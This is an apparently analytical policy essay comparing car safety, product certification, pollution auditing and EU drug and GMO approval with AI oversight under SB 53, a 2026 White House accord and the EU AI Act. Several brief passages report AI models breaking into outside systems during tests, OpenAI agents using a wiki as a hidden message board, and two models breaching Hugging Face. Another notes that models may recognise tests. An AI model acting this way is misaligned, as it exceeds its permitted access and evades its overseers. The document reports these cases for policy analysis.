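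The limit for the head is a score of 700. To calculate the score, a computer takes an interval of up to 15 milliseconds and finds the head's average acceleration, measured in multiples of gravity (g). It then works out:

(average acceleration)<sup>2.5</sup> × length of the interval in seconds.

The computer repeats this for every possible interval and keeps the highest result. A steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives 60<sup>2.5</sup> × 0.015, or about 418, which passes. A steady 80 g gives about 859, which fails. Because acceleration is raised to the power of 2.5, increasing it by a third roughly doubles the score. The car fails at a steady acceleration of just under 74 g over 15 milliseconds.

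Laboratory staff don't have to judge whether the car is safe. But someone at NHTSA had to set the limit at 700, and that was partly a policy decision, like the FDA's choice of significance level.

### Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

An earlier version of the same standard was challenged in court over its crash-test dummy. In 1970 and 1971 NHTSA revised Standard 208 to require "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupants and in practice meant air bags. Seat belts worked very well, but only 20 to 30% of people wore lap belts, and no more than 5% wore a lap and shoulder belt together. Every new car was to have full passive protection by August 1975.

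Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their argument that NHTSA could require only technology that already existed, because Congress had wanted the agency to push the industry to invent new technology. But the court agreed with the companies that the crash test was not objective.

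NHTSA had based its dummy on a specification that an engineering society had written for researchers. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, and it left too much freedom in how to build the head and chest. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met it and get different readings from identical crashes. Under today's head limit, the same car might pass with a score of 650 on one dummy and fail with 750 on the other. A company could pass its own test, certify the car and then face penalties because the car failed with NHTSA's dummy.

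The court held that an objective test must give identical results when someone exactly repeats the conditions, must follow a rational procedure, and must take its result from instruments and not from "the subjective opinions of human beings". NHTSA had promised not to penalise a company if the difference in results came from the dummies. The judges called this promise "illusory", because officials would have to decide case by case whether the dummies had caused the difference. They struck down the dummy specification and postponed the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had issued a better specification.

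Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" simply meant measurable, and that Congress had required the safety standard to be objective but not the equipment used to check compliance. He pointed out that the majority's definition would invalidate even a rule that a dummy's limbs must stay inside a rolling car, because someone has to look to see whether they do. He also warned that the ruling would indefinitely delay a device that could save lives.

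In 1973, NHTSA added a section to its regulations for detailed dummy specifications, as Rhule explains in a paper on crash testing. Air bags took much longer, and Congress eventually required them in the front seats of all new cars from the 1998 model year. The ruling accounts for only part of that delay, because there were many other legal and political fights in between.

The companies had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to a human body. The judges did not decide that point, because the test had already failed on consistency. A test can therefore be objective in the court's sense and still measure the wrong thing.

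### The General Motors ignition switch

Standards cover only dangers that someone has anticipated. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars of the 2000s, the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the air bags could not inflate in a crash. No federal standard specified how much force it should take to turn the key. A Cobalt with a faulty switch could pass a crash test as long as the key stayed in "run".

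The 1966 Act allows for this by also requiring companies to recall cars with safety defects that no standard covers, but someone has to recognise the defect first. GM engineers knew by 2004 that the cars could stall, but the company treated this as an inconvenience to customers. GM did not begin the recall until February 2014, and the recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and agreed to pay $900 million.

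NHTSA had missed the problem too. In 2007, its defects office first looked at GM air bags that failed to inflate but decided against a formal investigation, according to Work Truck's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. A later audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed weak data analysis, shortages of staff and training, and the agency's failure to use its authority over carmakers. Eight years after that audit, the inspector general found that the defects office still did not consistently document its evidence or follow its own procedures for escalating a problem (DOT OIG, 2023).

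The work is difficult even for a well-run office. In the year to March 2026, NHTSA received about 76,000 complaints from vehicle owners and opened 38 investigations, according to its *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. To find the ignition fault, an investigator would have had to connect one driver's report of a stalled engine with another's report of an air bag that did not inflate.

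### Cars that drive themselves

NHTSA has not yet written a standard for automated driving, although the danger is well known. Federal standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests how well software drives. A company that adds automated driving to a car with ordinary controls can certify the car under the existing standards. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can treat bad driving by the software as a defect. Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox all issued recalls of automated driving systems between 2022 and 2025.

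A vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals cannot meet standards written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption first. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). When NHTSA decides whether to grant an exemption, it acts much like a test-and-approve agency, except that it has no driving standard to judge the vehicle against. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the government has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Such changes would let companies self-certify more of these vehicles.

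The administration is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The White House budget office lists a planned NHTSA rule that would eventually use tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Such tests will be harder to specify than a crash-test dummy, because a company can train its software to handle the exact test route if NHTSA publishes it, but changing the route makes the results harder to repeat.

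### European type approval and the Volkswagen diesels

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new model. A testing organisation designated by that authority runs or witnesses the tests. Approval in one member country allows the company to sell the model in all of them.

Volkswagen showed that a company can fool such a system. Its engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test, partly by detecting that nobody was turning the steering wheel, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide. German officials and the US Environmental Protection Agency had approved the cars. American law requires prior approval for emissions, though not for crash safety. Researchers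 at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between test and road emissions in 2014 after driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

A company willing to cheat on a government test would probably also sign a false certificate, so the fraud does not show that self-certification would have worked better. It does show the value of checking products in ordinary use, and the EU has since added road tests and more checks on cars already sold. AI testers may need similar checks, because a model may come to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

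### California's SB 53

The closest AI counterpart to self-certification is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

Each of these companies must explain in a published framework which capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, how it assesses its models and what safeguards it applies. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role of any outside evaluators. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework.

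| Step | New car under NHTSA | Frontier model under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | NHTSA | Each developer |
| Producing the evidence | The car company; later, NHTSA's contractors | The developer, with outside evaluators if it chooses |
| Judging the evidence | The car company first; NHTSA if a test car fails | The developer |
| Acting on the judgement | The car company sells; NHTSA can order a recall | The developer releases; the attorney general can seek fines |

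SB 53 sets no common standard and no official test of whether a model meets one. If car safety worked this way, one company could crash its cars at 35 miles per hour and accept a head-injury score of 700, while another crashed them at 25 and accepted 1,000. Both would comply if they published their numbers and kept to them. California can penalise a developer for breaking its commitments, but not for the commitments being too weak. A developer can also change its thresholds if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

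Defenders of SB 53 argue that it is too early to fix a common standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on the companies' expertise, makes them disclose their evidence and gives government bodies a way to check their claims. Ziosi expects the evidence to inform later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi also acknowledges that California needs better capacity to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports.

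The *Chrysler* case supports part of this defence. NHTSA adopted a research tool as a legal test before anyone had specified it properly, and the requirement failed in court. But NHTSA produced a better specification the following year, because Congress had made it responsible for writing standards and the judges had told it what was missing. SB 53 makes no California agency responsible for writing a common capability threshold, so the state might never adopt one, even if companies publish frameworks for years.

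## Underwriters Laboratories and private testing

California has no agency that writes a common standard for AI models. American electrical goods got common standards mostly through private organisations, including Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with money from fire insurers. No general federal law requires a company to have a laboratory test a toaster before selling it, but a company that skips testing will struggle to get its products into large shops, offices and new buildings.

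### From fire insurers to a safety mark

The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago was lit by about 160,000 electric bulbs, with miles of new wiring close to walls of jute and plaster. Insurers who remembered the Great Chicago Fire considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and then wrote the policies, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). Merrill had already suggested a testing service to his employer, an association of insurers in Boston, which turned him down. In Chicago, two regional insurers' organisations gave him modest support, and he set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

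Merrill's first test was of an asbestos paper that its maker called fireproof and non-absorbent. He found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture and was no good as electrical insulation. UL's later work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, but its fibres killed people who breathed them in, a danger that a fire test could not have revealed.

The early insurers had a strong reason to want honest tests, because they paid when an approved product burned a building down. In 1906 Merrill added a label for individual products. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, the 1903 fire helped inspire the label, and Merrill was struck by how easily companies could sell worthless fire equipment. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers' national board and concentrated on paid testing for manufacturers. By 1923 it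 was issuing 50 million labels a month, as many as it had issued in all of 1915.

### How a product gets the mark

To certify an electric heater, a company starts with a published standard, which might specify how hot the casing may get and what must happen if someone knocks the heater over. UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, and has written more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. Other private organisations write standards too. Under the federal workplace rules, a laboratory can generally use one only if the writers considered the views of industry, users, consumers and government.

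OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) describes what happens next. The laboratory tests a sample of the heater against the standard. If the sample passes, an inspector visits the factory to check that it can make heaters that meet the standard. The laboratory then certifies the heater and allows the company to put the laboratory's mark on each one. Certified products are often called "listed" because the laboratory also publishes their names.

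Inspectors return to the factory from time to time to check that the heaters still match the one the laboratory tested. Otherwise the company could send in a well-made sample and then switch to a cheaper thermostat. NHTSA deals with the same problem by buying the cars it tests from dealers.

A mark can still mislead, because counterfeiters copy it, sometimes with spelling mistakes, and because modifying a certified machine voids its approval. OSHA does not accept Europe's CE mark, which manufacturers can often apply on their own authority.

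### Who makes certification necessary

UL cannot stop anyone from selling an uncertified heater. Its influence comes from people who refuse to install, insure, stock or use one.

In construction, the refusal usually comes from a local inspector. Most states and cities have adopted as law the National Electrical Code, which a private association publishes. The code leaves approving equipment to the "authority having jurisdiction", typically the city or county electrical inspector. Most inspectors have neither the laboratory nor the time to examine a new switchboard themselves, so they look for the mark, though in principle they could judge the equipment safe without one. The City of Boise, for example, refers people to the federal list of recognised laboratories.

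Insurers can charge more for a building with uncertified equipment, or decline to cover it. Retailers can act faster. After a series of hoverboard fires in late 2015, Amazon demanded that sellers prove their boards met safety standards. UL soon produced a standard for the whole device, and in February 2016 the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned companies that it would regard boards that did not meet it as defective. In 2023 New York City banned the sale of electric bicycles that an accredited laboratory had not certified to a UL standard. In both cases UL wrote the technical requirements and others made them binding.

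The widest legal requirement applies to workplaces. OSHA's rules require most electrical equipment at work to be certified by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", though OSHA itself does not approve products. An employer who uses an uncertified machine breaks the rule, even if the manufacturer sold it lawfully.

OSHA's earlier rules had named UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with roots in the insurance industry. OSHA opened the system to competitors in 1988 and recognised the first laboratory under the new rules in 1989, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*. The federal regulation, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (eCFR), requires applicants to show that they have the staff, equipment and procedures to test particular kinds of product. OSHA inspects the laboratory, publishes a preliminary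 finding and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. Recognition lasts five years, and the laboratory pays for OSHA's reviews and audits, much as drug companies pay for the FDA's. OSHA can also revoke recognition, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

### When the manufacturer pays the tester

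A heater company can choose among the laboratories that OSHA has recognised for heaters, while a drug company applying to the FDA has no such choice. A laboratory that fails many products may therefore lose customers to one that fails fewer.

UL's first defence was to charge the same whether or not a product passed. According to its authorised history, about half of the products submitted in its early decades passed, and UL refused to consult for companies whose products had failed. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurers, reviewed its findings. Charging the same either way removes the crudest incentive to pass products, but a laboratory still wants the manufacturer to come back with its next product. UL's testing business is now a for-profit company, listed on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024 and controlled by a non-profit organisation.

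The federal rule requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of manufacturers and vendors. Manufacturers pay for the tests, so in practice the rule restricts ownership and other ties. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, a notice about renewing one laboratory's recognition, OSHA made a preliminary finding that the laboratory had failed the independence requirement. But OSHA's policy sometimes allows a laboratory facing commercial or financial pressures to keep its recognition.

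### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what such pressures do comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

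For the plants in the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then visited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles such as soot. Back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be in compliance. The new system cut such false reports by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

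The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Even infrequent back-checks can deter cheating. If engineers repeat one reading in five, chosen at random, an auditor who files a single false reading has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but one who files ten has only about an 11% chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>). The experiment can't show how much the back-checks contributed on their own, because the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking together.

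A product laboratory faces the same temptation to please whoever pays. Back-checking would be easier for heaters than for smokestacks, because OSHA could buy certified heaters in shops and send them to a second laboratory. Factory follow-up visits are a weaker check on the laboratory, because the laboratory that certified the product also makes the visits. Assigning laboratories at random would be harder for specialised products that only one or two laboratories can test.

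But the Gujarat plants had little reason to want an honest audit. They needed a document for the regulator, and the people breathing the smoke were mostly neighbours, who had no say in hiring the auditor. With heaters, by contrast, a wrong test could lose the buyer a house and lose retailers and insurers money, so a laboratory known for passing dangerous heaters would soon have a mark that nobody wanted. The rates of false reporting in Gujarat are therefore weak evidence of how often UL or its competitors get a test wrong.

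The fall in emissions also depended on the pollution board, which could punish plants and even close them. If nobody had been able to act on the honest reports, the plants would have had much less reason to clean up.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the company heads promised to bring in outside auditors of their own. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signing followed several incidents in which AI models had got into outside computer systems during tests.

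Each company agreed to four layers of control. It must monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team must check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" must then check this too, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Finally, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

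Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord imposes no legal penalty on companies that break their promises.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor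 model safety’* that they set no date for the auditors to finish.

| | Product certification by UL and its competitors | Audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published, with a say for people outside the company | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January |
| Accreditation | OSHA recognises and audits laboratories | None |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The AI company |
| Publication | A public mark, though the full test report usually stays private | Reports to a board committee, with no duty to publish |
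| Consequence of failure | No mark, so inspectors, employers and shops may refuse the product | The company should fix the problem, but may still release the model |

The two systems match only on who pays. The most important difference is in the first row, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. A UL engineer measures a heater against limits that the manufacturer cannot change on its own. The accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a company planned to test its models once a year for help with biological weapons, and did so, the auditor could report that the control was working even if the model had changed every month. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the internal standards are due.

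Nobody has to approve the auditors, either. In the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from the accreditation rules she recommends, but she is right about the accord. OSHA's rules for laboratories cover all three points.

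AI auditing also resembles the Gujarat case more than heater testing in that the people harmed may not be customers. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have bought anything from the company that made the model. The company's customers therefore have less reason to insist on a strict audit than people who plug in their own heaters. To copy the Gujarat reforms, the six companies could pay into a common fund, which would assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. Such a system would be fairly easy to design, but few organisations have the skills to do the audits, and each would need access to models and security arrangements that the companies keep secret.

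The accord could become stricter, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and the text allows for later laws. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chairman of the White House AI task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until 12 February, to work out how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

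UL also started without accreditation or legal force, but it had insurers who could refuse to cover a building. A self-regulatory body for AI could write the missing standard and decide who is fit to audit. It would still need insurers, large customers or government buyers willing to turn down a model that failed.

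## Scientific opinions and legal decisions in the European Union

For medicines and some foods, the European Union (EU) has one public body assess a product and another decide whether it can be sold. A scientific agency writes an opinion on the product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then takes the binding decision after member countries have had a chance to vote on a draft. A company needs permission before it can sell, as a drug company does in the United States, but the EU experts who judge the evidence cannot give that permission. UL also relies on others to act on its findings. If it finds that a heater is dangerous, an inspector, an insurer or a shop has to turn it away.

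### How the EU approves a medicine

A company with a new drug for cancer, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease must apply for a single authorisation that covers the whole EU. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) committee for human medicines assesses the application. Each member country nominates an expert to the committee, usually from its national medicines agency.

Two committee members lead the work, each with a separate team. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the teams assess the evidence independently, so one may catch what the other misses. The company gets a list of questions by day 120, and the day count pauses while it answers them. The committee has 210 days, or 150 for a drug of major interest to public health. With the pauses, an assessment usually takes about a year.

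The committee then votes on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that loses can ask for a re-examination. New lead assessors take over, but they may use only the data that the committee had the first time.

After the final opinion, the Commission normally decides within 67 days. EMA has 15 days to send the opinion, the Commission has 15 to draft a decision, member countries have 22 to comment, and the Commission has another 15 to finish. The Commission rarely departs from the opinion, and must give detailed reasons if it does. It held up one drug in January 2025, and Moran (2025) wrote in *Leqembi review stalls again at European regulator* that the Commission would usually "nod through" the agency's recommendation.

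The EU has reformed its medicines law without ending this division of work. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and most of the new rules apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The standard assessment will fall from 210 days to 180, and EMA will have two scientific committees for human medicines instead of five. In the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), accelerated assessments stay at 150 days, so they will be only 30 days shorter than standard ones, instead of 60. The text also allows the committee to stop an assessment early if the data are too poor, and to consider evidence that the company did not submit. The Commission proposed in 2023 to cut its own stage from 67 days to 46.

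### Lecanemab

Lecanemab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques from the brain. The Japanese company Eisai developed it with Biogen, the maker of aducanumab. In their main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease received lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. Doctors scored the patients' memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale, where higher scores are worse. Patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66.

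The drug also caused brain swelling in 12.6% of patients and raised the risk of brain bleeding. Most cases were mild, but a few were serious. In July 2024, EMA's committee recommended refusal because the side effects outweighed a modest benefit, according to pharmaphorum's *After delay, Alzheimer's drug Leqembi gets green light in EU*.

Eisai asked for a re-examination, and the committee looked more closely at the ApoE4 gene. About 33% of treated patients with two copies had swelling, compared with 8.9% of the rest. Patients with two copies were only about 16% of those on the drug but about two-fifths of the swelling cases. Excluding them raised the drug's advantage over placebo from 0.45 to 0.53 points. In November the committee backed lecanemab for people with one copy or none, according to EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease*.

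The committee changed its answer without a new trial because it considered a narrower group of patients. It still had to decide whether a benefit of half a point on an 18-point scale was worth a 9% chance of brain swelling. The trial provided both numbers, but its results could not settle how to weigh one against the other. In Europe, a scientific committee makes that choice, much of which is risk management in the Red Book's terms.

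The drug then got stuck at the legal stage.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | EMA's committee recommends refusal |
| 14 November 2024 | The committee backs the drug for a restricted group, by majority vote |
| January 2025 | The Commission asks the committee to consider new safety information |
| 24 February 2025 | The committee reaffirms its opinion, by consensus |
| 21 March 2025 | Member countries fail to reach the required majority for or against |
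| 7 April 2025 | An Appeal Committee of member countries takes up the case |
| 15 April 2025 | The Commission authorises the drug |

According to EMA, the Commission asked the scientists whether safety reports that had arrived since November changed their opinion, and whether the instructions for reducing the risks were clear enough. It had not overruled them, and they kept their opinion. A month later, the member countries could not agree on the decision, although their own nominees had agreed on the science.

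Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patient groups, praised the careful review but wrote to the health commissioner to express "grave concerns" about the delays. The legal stage took 152 days, 85 more than normal. This was a small part of Europe's lag behind the United States, where the FDA fully approved lecanemab in July 2023. The scientific assessment, which included a refusal and a re-examination, accounted for much more of the lag.

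### Food safety after mad cow disease

In 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". A European Parliament inquiry then accused the Commission of playing down the danger to protect the beef market. The Commission moved its scientific committees out of the department that ran farm policy, and in 2002 the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The reasoning resembled the American case for breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, but the EU also took the final decision away from the scientists.

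EFSA has six months to give its opinion on a genetically modified crop, not counting time spent waiting for more data it has requested from the company. Many applications take years. Once EFSA gives its opinion, the Commission has three months to propose a decision to the member countries.

Pesticides go through a longer process. One member country first assesses the active ingredient, normally within a year. EFSA collects comments for 60 days and has another 120 days to reach a conclusion, or more if it needs extra information. The Commission then has six months to propose whether to approve the ingredient. Member countries vote on the proposal and have sometimes deadlocked, as they did over the weedkiller glyphosate. If the ingredient is approved, each country decides which products containing it may go on sale.

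### Votes on genetically modified crops

A qualified majority requires 55% of the member countries, or 15 of the 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population between them. Governments need the same majority to reject a crop as to approve it. If 14 countries with 45% of the population vote yes, eight with 25% vote no, and five with 30% abstain, neither side has a qualified majority.

Abstentions make such a result much more likely. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population and often abstains on these crops when the parties in its government disagree. Supporters then need countries with about four-fifths of the remaining population to reach 65%.

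According to EUbusiness, if the first committee rejects the draft or reaches no majority, the Commission can take it to the Appeal Committee, where more senior officials vote on it. A qualified majority against the draft would stop it. If there is still no majority either way, the Commission has to decide.

The European Parliament routinely objects to draft GMO authorisations, but its objections do not bind the Commission. Greens/EFA's *Why the European Parliament opposes new EU GMO authorisations in vain* counted 36 such objections from December 2015 onward. Member countries had failed to reach a qualified majority in 34 of those cases and had not yet held a final vote on the other two.

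In December 2025 the Commission allowed companies to import four modified crops for food and animal feed for ten years. The European Commission (2025) said it had a "legal obligation to decide" after the usual deadlock. It could refuse authorisation, but it would need a good reason to reject a crop that EFSA had found safe, and would have to defend that reason in court. Feedinfo, a trade publication, slightly overstates the obligation by describing it as a duty to authorise the crops.

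The Commission has been much less willing to let farmers grow genetically modified crops. In 2005 EFSA gave a favourable opinion on growing 1507, an insect-resistant maize. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed the maize in 2014. This fell short of a qualified majority against it, but the Commission still did not authorise it. Since 2015 countries have been able to ban growing a modified crop on their own territory without disputing EFSA's findings, and more than half have done so.

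### Why governments accept one kind of opinion and dispute the other

EMA's committee considers whether a drug does more good than harm, which is most of what a government would want to know. EFSA considers only whether a modified crop is safe. Many of the governments that oppose these crops object for other reasons, such as the use of weedkillers, the power of seed companies or their voters' dislike of the technology. EU food law allows decision-makers to consider legitimate factors beyond the science, so governments can still dispute many points after EFSA gives a favourable opinion.

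The political incentives also differ. A health minister who blocks a cancer drug will face complaints from patients, while an agriculture minister who votes against modified maize will face them mainly from importers and livestock farmers, and can rely on the Commission to keep animal feed imports going anyway.

EU law also leaves medicine prices and public payment to each country, so a health minister who thinks a drug is poor value can accept its authorisation and then decline to pay for it. A government that dislikes genetically modified animal feed has no comparable way to refuse it later, so it has to oppose authorisation in the committee.

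### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses only part of this system. Scientists advise the Commission and the Commission takes binding decisions, but a developer does not need permission before it releases a general-purpose model. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". These include models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and, by presumption, any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

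A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. A model of the same size with 20 trillion word fragments takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold, although the two models may have almost the same abilities.

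Reaching the threshold therefore creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, size and number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

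The Act also created a panel of independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission says the panel has 60 members. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of member countries' representatives. The panel has to ask the Commission to request any information it needs from a developer.

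| Step | New medicine | Modified crop | AI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | EU law and EMA guidelines | EU law and EFSA guidelines | The developer, within the AI Act's general duties |
| Producing the evidence | The drug company | The seed company | The developer; the Commission can run its own tests |
| Judging the evidence | EMA's committee | EFSA's scientists | The developer first; the Commission if it steps in |
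| Acting on the judgement | The Commission, with a vote by member countries if needed | The Commission, usually after a deadlocked vote | The developer releases; the Commission can restrict or recall |

EMA's committee must give an opinion on every application before the drug goes on sale, while the AI panel chooses when to send an alert and the Commission may decide not to follow it up. The AI Office, which supervises the developers, is part of the Commission, so once the Commission steps in, it can both judge the evidence and act on it, as the FDA does.

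### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the new powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Normally it must first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

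The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access.

The EU has since amended the Act. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

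The AI Office used them within a month. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. But Cornelißen writes that the Commission had not confirmed whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, and that most requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

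The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its tests alone do not show that the Commission had used its power to evaluate models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases".

He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had reported to the Commission that some of the agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. In July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

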